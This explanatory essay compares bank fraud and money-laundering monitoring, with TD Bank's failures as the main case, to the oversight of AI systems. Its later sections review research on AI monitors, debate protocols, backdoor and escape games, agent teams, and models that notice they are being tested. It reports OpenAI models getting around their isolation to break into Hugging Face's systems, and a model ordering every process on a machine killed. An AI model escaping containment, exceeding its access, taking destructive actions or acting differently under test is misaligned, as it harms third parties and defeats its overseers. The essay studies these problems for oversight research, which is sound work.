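Researchers can make up for the missing labels by simulating the criminals. Project Hertha, published in 2025, tested whether the operator of a payment system could help banks find launderers. The project was a collaboration between the Bank of England and the BIS Innovation Hub, the technology arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation for central banks. The operator sees payments between all the banks, while a bank sees only its own customers' side of a payment.

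The team used generative AI models, trained on anonymised bank records, to create one year of data for eight artificial banks, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. It then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. In one type, money from many accounts flows into a single account and out again to many others. About 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions were criminal.

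The simulated banks had a lot of data on their own customers, including their cash and card payments. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with a code for each of the two accounts. The detectors learned from the first nine months of data, with labels for seven of the ten types of scheme, and then had to find criminal accounts in the last three months.

Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. If 1% of accounts in the test were criminal, each detector flagged as many accounts as there were criminal ones, so a detector that found 44% of the criminal accounts was wrong about 56% of those it flagged.

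| Criminal accounts found | Familiar schemes | Unfamiliar schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

The payment system's detector did worse on its own than the banks did, but its scores still helped them find 12% more criminal accounts. It was most useful for schemes that ran through many accounts at different banks. The scores probably helped because the payment system and the banks saw different data, whereas the deepfake detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested had all learned from the same fakes.

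Feeding the payment system's score into the bank's own model, which could learn from past cases when to rely on it, helped more than taking the higher of the two scores.

The improvement is small in absolute terms, about five percentage points. An earlier project, Aurora, reported that pooling data improved detection threefold and reduced false positives by 80%. But Aurora compared its results with those of banks that worked separately and used fixed rules, whereas Hertha's banks already had machine learning. Some of Aurora's gain may have come from replacing the rules.

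### Unfamiliar schemes and the limits of simulation

The wider view raised the share of criminal accounts found from 33% to 41% for the three types of scheme missing from the training labels. Labels for old schemes helped here too. Using only the payment system's data, a detector trained on the seven familiar types found 31% of the accounts in unfamiliar schemes, while one that had no labels and looked for unusual behaviour found 5%.

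A deep-learning model also did better on unfamiliar schemes. When banks used the payment system's scores, the model raised average precision on these schemes from 0.15 to 0.24. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall. On familiar schemes, it hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.56.

However, the unfamiliar schemes were less new than they sound. One of the three moved money in the same pattern as a familiar type, and its warning signs (dealings with risky countries, new accounts that abruptly changed their behaviour, and rapid movement of funds) all occurred in familiar types too. A detector could have found it by recognising parts it had seen before. Real launderers may invent schemes that have less in common with the old methods.

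The simulated schemes came from experts' descriptions, so Hertha tested whether detectors could find kinds of laundering that experts already know about. A simulation can't show how much real laundering is of those kinds. The simulated launderers didn't react to the detectors, and every account in the training data for familiar schemes had a correct label. The simulation had no business accounts, although launderers often use shell companies.

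The comparison between banks working alone and banks with help is more reliable than either recall figure, because both groups faced the same artificial criminals. But the size of the gain depends on how many schemes the team spread across several banks.

Hertha's 44% is a share of accounts flagged, so it can't be compared with Europol's estimate that authorities recover less than 2% of illicit funds. The BIS Innovation Hub considers its results successful partly because of that comparison, but a bank could flag an account long after the money had left it.

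### How TD Bank's monitoring fell behind

The best-documented failure of real monitoring happened at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. The bank and its US parent company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Both companies accepted the plea agreement's Statement of Facts as accurate.

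From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's monitoring system left 92% of transactions unchecked, which made up 74% of the value, or $18.3 trillion. Since about 2011 it had excluded domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and transfers between accounts at the bank. Much of the unchecked money was surely wages, rent and other ordinary payments. But even a perfect detector can't find laundering in transactions it never receives, and a recall figure based only on the monitored transactions wouldn't have revealed the gap.

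From at least 2014 to late 2022, TD added no rules for the remaining transactions and removed at least nine. Around 2011 it had switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, planning to adjust and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. In the meantime, two laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that set off no alerts.

Meanwhile the bank introduced new products, including Zelle, an app for sending money to other people. It began offering Zelle in April 2017 but didn't monitor those payments at all until March 2020. In August 2020 it added Zelle to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD's personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. To set off an alert by sending money through Zelle alone,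 a personal customer would have had to use over 90% of the 30-day limit in five days. In July 2021 executives nevertheless told the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that the bank was monitoring Zelle with these rules.

TD also largely stopped testing its thresholds. In the usual test, analysts examine a sample of cases just below a threshold, and if many of them deserve a report, the bank lowers the threshold. This is one of the few ways to estimate what a monitoring system misses when no victim complains. In 2018, after another bank had settled a case partly over its failure to run such tests, a senior TD executive assured colleagues that TD did a lot of this work, but between 2018 and 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

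### Ignored warnings and flat budgets

TD's problem wasn't that nobody knew. Its own staff, auditors, consultants and regulator all pointed out weaknesses:

| Year | Who gave the warning | What they found or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Staff | Proposed rules to cover domestic electronic transfers; an executive refused |
| 2013 | OCC | The bank needed procedures for adding scenarios as risks changed |
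| 2015 | OCC | The bank should monitor high-risk customers more closely |
| 2018 | Internal auditors | The rules used an outdated list of high-risk countries |
| 2019 | A consultant | Outdated settings produced so many alerts that staff struggled to focus on serious risks |
| 2020 | Internal auditors | The bank still had no procedure for adding scenarios |

After the 2015 warning, TD began work on rules for high-risk customers, then stopped, partly because of the cost. It told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the rules were in development, but never introduced them.

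The bank expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, which executives called a "flat cost paradigm". Spending on US money-laundering controls was lower in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. In August 2019, executives looking for savings postponed work on new scenarios because it would need new data and a lot of effort, and they never completed it.

The lack of feedback made these savings look harmless. A bank that removes a rule immediately sees fewer alerts and needs fewer analysts, but it doesn't see the laundering that the rule would have caught. When TD's executives reviewed threshold changes for monitoring high-risk countries, they approved only those that would reduce false positives or have no effect.

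The harm from missed laundering usually became visible only when the police got involved. One network used at least five shell companies to move nearly $120 million through TD over more than 13 months. The bank filed its first suspicious activity report on the network after law enforcement alerted it in April 2022.

Another launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved more than $470 million through TD's branches, sometimes depositing over a million dollars in cash in a day. He had tried many banks, and told investigators that he used TD for most of his money because its policies were by far the most permissive. His statement is direct evidence of the displacement that loss statistics can only suggest, though it comes from only one criminal.

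Branch staff suspected Sze, and internal reports in 2020 repeatedly singled out his network's purchases of bank cheques. The executive who received those reports didn't read them carefully because she wrongly assumed that colleagues were getting them too, a problem that better detection software would not have solved.

In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*, Monaco called the penalty the largest ever under the US money-laundering law. Prosecutors based it on TD's lack of an effective programme on every day from January 2014 through October 2023. The case shows that a monitoring system can lose much of its value without any clever evasion, just because the bank's products and customers change while its rules don't. TD is an extreme case, though, and it doesn't show how many other banks have let their monitoring decay.

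### What US authorities now ask of banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their approach to these systems. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to check a model before first using it, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep checking as products and customers change. If TD had followed this advice for its scenarios, it would probably have found the Zelle problem quickly.

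But the guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It also excludes simple rule-based software, generative AI and agentic AI. So it may not cover the kind of fixed rules that TD neglected, or a language model that reviews alerts. Banks are still supposed to control such tools through their general risk management, and regulators can act against unsafe practices.

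The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on how these principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems, and said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

For most models, the most useful part of the advice is to compare outputs with outcomes. That is also the hardest part to follow in money-laundering monitoring, because a bank that reports a suspicious customer may never hear about the case again, whereas a lender eventually learns who repaid a loan.

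FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule, would require banks to keep their controls up to date as their risks change. If a bank's own tests showed that a new activity was risky and the bank did nothing, its controls would no longer count as reasonably designed. FinCEN also warns against "paper programs" that only appear to meet the requirements. Independent testing would still be required.

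The proposal would also restrain auditors and examiners, who should not replace a bank's judgement with their own. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, only significant or systemic failures to carry it out would lead to serious action. This may spare banks pointless work on low-risk customers, but TD's problem was that its auditors and examiners were right and the bank didn't act. Failures as long and widespread as TD's would presumably still count as systemic.

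Using AI could count in a bank's favour. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank uses tools such as AI that demonstrate its programme is effective, and whether it gives law enforcement highly useful information. Judging how useful that information is would require the kind of data that GAO found agencies usually didn't collect. Mondaq's legal commentary *Modernizing AML/CFT* adds that using AI would not protect a bank from enforcement.

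Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* says that comments are due by 9 June 2026 and that FinCEN wants the rule to take effect 12 months after issuing the final version. On that schedule, the rule can't apply before mid-2027.

Cornerstone, a bulletin from US Homeland Security Investigations, warns that fraudsters test detectors by trial and error, for example by submitting the same fake identity with slight changes to the face or background. It recommends retraining models on fresh data that include such attacks. A bank can make its own fake identities and label them correctly, but to make examples of laundering it would have to guess what launderers are doing, as Hertha's experts did.

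### Checking an AI that clears alerts

Because so many alerts are false, banks have a reason to let AI close the unpromising ones. None of these US documents gives measured results for this use of AI or specifies how many wrongly closed alerts would be acceptable.

Testing it would take more work than a bank might expect. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 deserve a report, and an AI system closes 8,000. Analysts recheck a random 200 of the closed alerts and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the system might be wrongly closing up to 120 alerts a month, nearly a quarter of the 500 that deserve a report. If analysts rechecked 1,000 and again found no mistakes, the upper limit would fall to about 24 alerts, or 5% of the 500.

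Even then, the analysts' opinion is the only standard. If they and the AI system overlook the same kind of laundering, the recheck won't reveal it, however large the sample is.

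## Direct evidence on AI systems that monitor other AI systems

A bank can't tell how much laundering its detector misses, because for most payments nobody knows whether the money is being laundered. Researchers who study AI oversight can avoid this problem by staging a task in which they know what counts as a failure. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from games, exam questions and staged projects, and much less comes from monitors in daily use.

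### When the monitored model is stronger

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between it and the model it oversees. Language models played four games in which one side, Houdini, tried to get away with something and the other, the Guard, tried to stop it.

The researchers scored the players with the Elo system from chess. In each game a model has one score as Guard and another as Houdini, and the difference between two players' scores gives the odds:

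chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) / 400))

The Guard wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They theorize that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the target is 400 points ahead in general ability.

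| Game | What the Guard has to do | How scores change as models improve | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among them | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The Guard's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the other model put into a program | Both rise, Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
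| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The Guard's rises, Houdini's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would also be right half the time. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other games, so the four percentages can't be compared directly.

Backdoor Code looks worst for the overseer because attackers gained more from extra ability than Guards did. That gain came mainly from getting better at writing faults that worked. Stronger models' working faults were no more likely to get past the Guard than weaker models' were. The faults were simple enough that a human would often have noticed them.

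All the models in these games misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The models also date from early 2025 or before. I trust the differences between the games more than any of the percentages.

### Overseeing in several steps

A company could try to close the gap gradually by having a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The 400-point estimates are already based on the best number of steps.

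Suppose that a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either skill, and that the target is 500 points more able than the trusted overseer. If the overseer monitors the target directly, the Guard is 300 points behind and has a 15% chance of success. With one model halfway between them, the Guard is 50 points behind at each of two steps and has a 43% chance at each, so both steps succeed 18% of the time. The overall chance falls to 16% with three steps and 14% with four, because every step has to succeed.

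Extra steps help much more in games that strongly favour the Guard. In games that favour Houdini at equal ability, a single step is best.

The calculation multiplies the chances as though the steps were independent. But a model that fooled its overseer at the first step would become the overseer at the second. Engels and colleagues mention that errors could build up in this way but don't model it.

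They also calculate the risk if a company has to repeat the whole process and a single failure would be permanent. With a 10% chance of failure each time, at least one failure is more likely than not within seven rounds.

### Why a second monitor may add little

The deepfake detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same fakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same problem in language models. They started from an existing measure, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

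chance agreement = (accuracy 1 × accuracy 2) + (error rate 1 × error rate 2)

overlap = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two monitors each catch 900 of 1,000 harmful runs and their errors are independent, they agree on 820 runs, of which both catch 810 and both miss 10. If they actually agree on 910, the overlap is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, and both miss 55 runs instead of 10.

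| Overlap | Harmful runs that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The second monitor has a recall of 90% in every row. A company that tested each monitor separately could not tell which row described its monitors. It would have to run both on the same cases and compare the results case by case.

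Similar monitors have the small advantage that their false positives also overlap. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, two identical monitors together still flag 1%, while two independent ones flag almost 2%.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for how confident each model is and to stop counting two different wrong answers as agreement. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The overlap in models' mistakes beyond what chance would produce increased with their accuracy.

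That is a bad sign for a company that buys its monitor from a competitor in the hope that it will be independent. But exam questions differ greatly from logs of an agent's commands, and nobody has shown that the overlap is as large in those logs. The cause of the trend is also unclear. Question difficulty explained little of it, and it was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

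### Judges that favour answers like their own

Earlier studies had found that language models rate their own output too highly. Some public rankings that use a model as judge therefore exclude that model's own answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough.

Nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

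All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models may resemble good judges more, so the researchers also controlled for accuracy. The correlations then fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges.

Shared errors can produce this result without anything like loyalty in the judge. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will pass that answer from any model. A model judging its own answers shares all of the errors behind them, so self-preference may partly be the extreme case of the same effect. Hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer would not fix that part of self-preference.

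Differences between models are also useful when one trains another. Goel and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones, testing 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger models gained 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, and they gained most when the two models in a pair had made different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy within each pair.

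### Debate with a prover and an estimator

Debate is meant to produce correct judgements about work too complex for the judge to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person rules only on the small point where they end up disagreeing. For instance, one system writes a long change to a program, and the other says that a certain function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute until the person only has to check which version of a software library the company uses.

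A dishonest debater can defeat this by breaking an easy question into very hard pieces. The honest opponent may know that there is a flaw somewhere but be unable to find it. This problem, known as obfuscated arguments, has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

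1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

If the prover hides a fault so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can assign low probabilities to the claims. The prover then loses unless it can show that a particular probability is wrong.

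The researchers prove that an honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument made of claims it can resolve. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover does, even if the argument is unstable or deliberately obscure.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its claims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose a program is correct only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim is 99% likely, the chance that all are true is only 37%, so a one-point doubt about each claim makes the program more likely incorrect than correct. The same doubt about each test would hardly affect an argument that needs any 60 of 100 tests to pass.

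The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. For the owner of an honest system, these rejections are false positives, and the researchers accept them because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. An honest prover needs only one stable argument, but for some questions there may be none that it can find efficiently.

The proof also assumes that the person answers the small questions at the end correctly. It covers questions where either answer, yes or no, would have a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgement. Like most of the results on spam and fraud games, it describes an equilibrium. It doesn't show that training two real models against each other would reach it.

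An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

### What OpenAI monitors

In 2026, OpenAI has published a good deal about its own monitoring, partly because of an incident in July. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target the company.

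At the time, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes wider coverage. OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of one called Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

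The monitoring works in layers, starting with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token (the word or piece of a word it produces at each step). The classifiers pass anything worrying to larger AI investigators. These use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four layers that run before people respond: activation probes, a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation.

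This arrangement saves computing power because the expensive models process only a small part of the traffic. Even so, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

Adding layers to a chain of monitors lowers recall, whereas adding monitors that work side by side raises it. If the first layer passes on 90% of harmful cases, and the next two each keep 95% of the harmful cases that reach them, the chain catches 81%. Later layers can remove false positives, but they can't recover a case that the first layer didn't pass on.

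OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both periods run their full length, the activity could continue for about an hour. The teams are expected to pause the activity even if they are unsure, whereas Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud.

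OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides safeguards into three stages: containing models during research, monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, says that models are now trained without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A mechanism in research jobs also halts the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do about it.

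Error rates are much harder to find. OpenAI's August account gives the cost of monitoring but no recall and no false-positive rate.

OpenAI's October document lists several ways to look for misses, including tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, attacks by testers, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits could be the most informative, because they can turn up kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to simulate. Banks check transactions just below their alert thresholds for the same purpose, though TD Bank had mostly stopped doing so.

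OpenAI has also proposed a stricter standard for itself. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

A court may soon examine whether OpenAI's monitoring was good enough. California sued the company on 16 November, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. If the case goes ahead, it might bring out internal records like those that showed how TD's monitoring had failed.

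### Staff who no longer read the code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in production. OpenAI's reported use of monitors is compatible with this, because its monitors search for signs of bad behaviour, while debate is meant to establish whether difficult work is correct. A monitor could find nothing suspicious in an experiment whose conclusion is wrong.

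Someone still has to check AI's work, but people seem to be doing less of the checking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, says there is "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first Astra produced. The overlap between two copies of one model is presumably close to the maximum, so the second copy may add little.

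These are remarks by individuals. Bodkin and colleagues also looked at leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This could mean that reviewers were less careful or that the code had fewer problems.

The proposed remedy is a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible then have to explain it without help from AI, as students defend a thesis. They must thoroughly understand the design and how it behaves, and know the results well, but they don't have to explain a neural network's internal workings. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they fix the problem. A team that fails repeatedly can temporarily lose the right to release anything.

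The proposal has not been tested yet. An audit would show whether people understood the sampled work, but they might understand it and still share the AI's mistaken assumption. Audits might also make staff more careful about work that nobody audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more often.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

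Adding more AI reviewers can fail for a reason unrelated to shared knowledge. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases each program caught.

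In the other task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Here are the differences in safety score between teams and single agents, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
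| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

The researchers tested three kinds of review as a remedy: a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

Teams did best when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's teams back to about the level of single agents. It worked nearly as well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

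Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. The TD Bank executive who assumed colleagues were also getting the reports on Sze is a human example. An agent team might never run the finished program on real data, or an agent might see that the program missed sick patients and treat this as outside its task.

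To test the explanation, the researchers recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so the behaviours seem to explain 84% of it.

That figure may be too high, because another Claude model recorded the behaviours from the transcripts after being given each run's final result. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but a program's poor result could still have affected what it looked for. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

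The experiment also treats the single agent's choice as the right one. Someone who cared more about the budget could say the teams followed the instructions just as well. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

### Attacks on the monitor itself

Attackers could also use a monitor to get into a company's systems. The monitor reads text from the systems it watches, as a phishing filter reads an attacker's email, and it may have access to private logs or the power to stop other programs. If a company gives its monitor more access to improve recall, anyone who takes over the monitor gets that access too.

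### When the monitored model changes

Fraud detectors can lose accuracy because customers or criminals change. To test for the same problem in AI oversight, a researcher would keep one monitor fixed, run it on each new generation of models and count what it misses. No known study does this with a monitor in daily use.

The games that Engels and colleagues ran come fairly close to testing an old monitor against newer models, because each Guard faced Houdinis of different strengths. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, a fixed Guard lost more often to Houdinis with greater general ability, although in Backdoor Code this was mostly because weaker models couldn't write a working fault. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Houdinis did no better than weak ones. So an old monitor doesn't automatically fail against a new model, at least when the new model is only following a prompt to misbehave.

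The results from agent teams are less reassuring. On the sepsis task, the nine-agent team lost almost no safety with Sonnet 4.6 but lost 59 points with Mythos Preview. A company that tested the team only with Sonnet 4.6 would not have seen that loss before switching models. On the news task, by contrast, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

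OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar surprise with a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. It then added monitoring that follows a whole session and can pause the model until the user has looked at its actions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged all the ones they missed to be minor. But OpenAI had used the same kinds of failure to design the safeguards, so the replay shows that the company fixed known problems. It is weak evidence of how well the safeguards will work on the next model, much as a fraud detector's score on last year's fraud is weak evidence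 of how well it will catch this year's.

Models may also behave differently in tests. The Decoder reports that a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found signs that models could tell when they were being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses this problem and combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If a model recognises staged misbehaviour as a test, a monitor's recall could differ between the test and ordinary work, even if neither the model nor the monitor has changed.

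## Which lessons from fraud carry over to AI oversight

Fraud detectors have a record going back decades, and monitors of AI agents have almost none. Predicting how the monitors will do from how the detectors did is an argument by analogy. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: two things are alike in some known respects, one of them has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. For fraud and AI oversight, the argument might go like this:

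1. Fraudsters have adapted to detectors for decades, yet known losses have stayed within a limited range.
2. They stayed limited because of six conditions. Each loss is small, banks eventually learn the truth, they retrain quickly, their detectors use independent signals, they pay for what they miss, and every attempt costs the attacker something.
3. AI oversight meets the same conditions, or has something that does the same job.
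4. No other difference between the two would change the outcome.
5. Therefore, harm from AI agents will probably stay limited too.

Counting similarities isn't enough to judge an argument from analogy, because many similarities are irrelevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features cause the feature being inferred, and that there be no known essential difference between the two cases. Premises 2 and 4 are the claims that these two conditions hold.

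Premise 2 is hard to prove, since no country has removed one condition and kept the other five. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the same difficulty there, because history has no control group. Money laundering comes closest to a test. Banks look for it with similar software, but no victim complains and a miss may cost the bank nothing for years. TD Bank's monitoring deteriorated for about a decade under those conditions. That is only one bank, but it suggests feedback and liability matter a lot.

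Some conclusions need a stronger analogy than others. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. One later philosopher found this reasonable because Reid claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Similarly, the warning that a monitor may lose accuracy when the monitored model changes needs only modest support from the fraud case, but the prediction that harm will stay limited needs all of premises 2 to 4.

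### Small losses and known outcomes

Card frauds are small enough on average that a bank can miss thousands and stay in business, and it can track the total from month to month.

Most known misbehaviour by AI agents is minor too. In one incident that OpenAI's new safeguards missed in a replay, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out. However, the harms that worry people most are rare and large, and a good record on small incidents is little evidence about them. AI oversight therefore meets this condition only for everyday misbehaviour.

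AI oversight mostly fails the next condition, learning the truth, because an agent's hidden mistake often has no victim to report it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when there is no stable right answer to test against, developers often argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even if nobody ever certified those. A company could therefore show that its monitor matches its human reviewers without knowing how much the reviewers miss. Testing the monitor on planted misbehaviour helps because the right answer is known, but it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of.

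### Retraining and independent signals

A company can retrain a monitor about as fast as a bank can retrain a detector. The difficulty is getting labelled failures to train the monitor on.

The monitored model also changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's model, which may change without notice. A hospital that tested its monitor on Friday could be monitoring a different model on Monday. So AI developers meet the retraining condition fairly well, but their customers meet it much less well.

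The evidence on independent signals is mixed. A second source of data helped the banks in Project Hertha, and an AI monitor has more kinds of data to draw on than a fraud detector. But the monitor may have learned from much the same text as the agent, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a second language model adds little independence. A network log showing that the agent reached the internet is a better independent signal because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but no such log exists for a subtle error in research.

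### Who pays for a miss

UK banks improved their detectors partly because new rules made them refund victims. AI developers do pay for oversight. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the extra computing its monitoring uses. OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs stayed paused until staff moved them to more secure systems.

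These are the costs of preventing misses, but the harm from a miss may fall on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A developer that pays for prevention but not for the harm has a reason to spend too little on prevention, especially if its rivals carry on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

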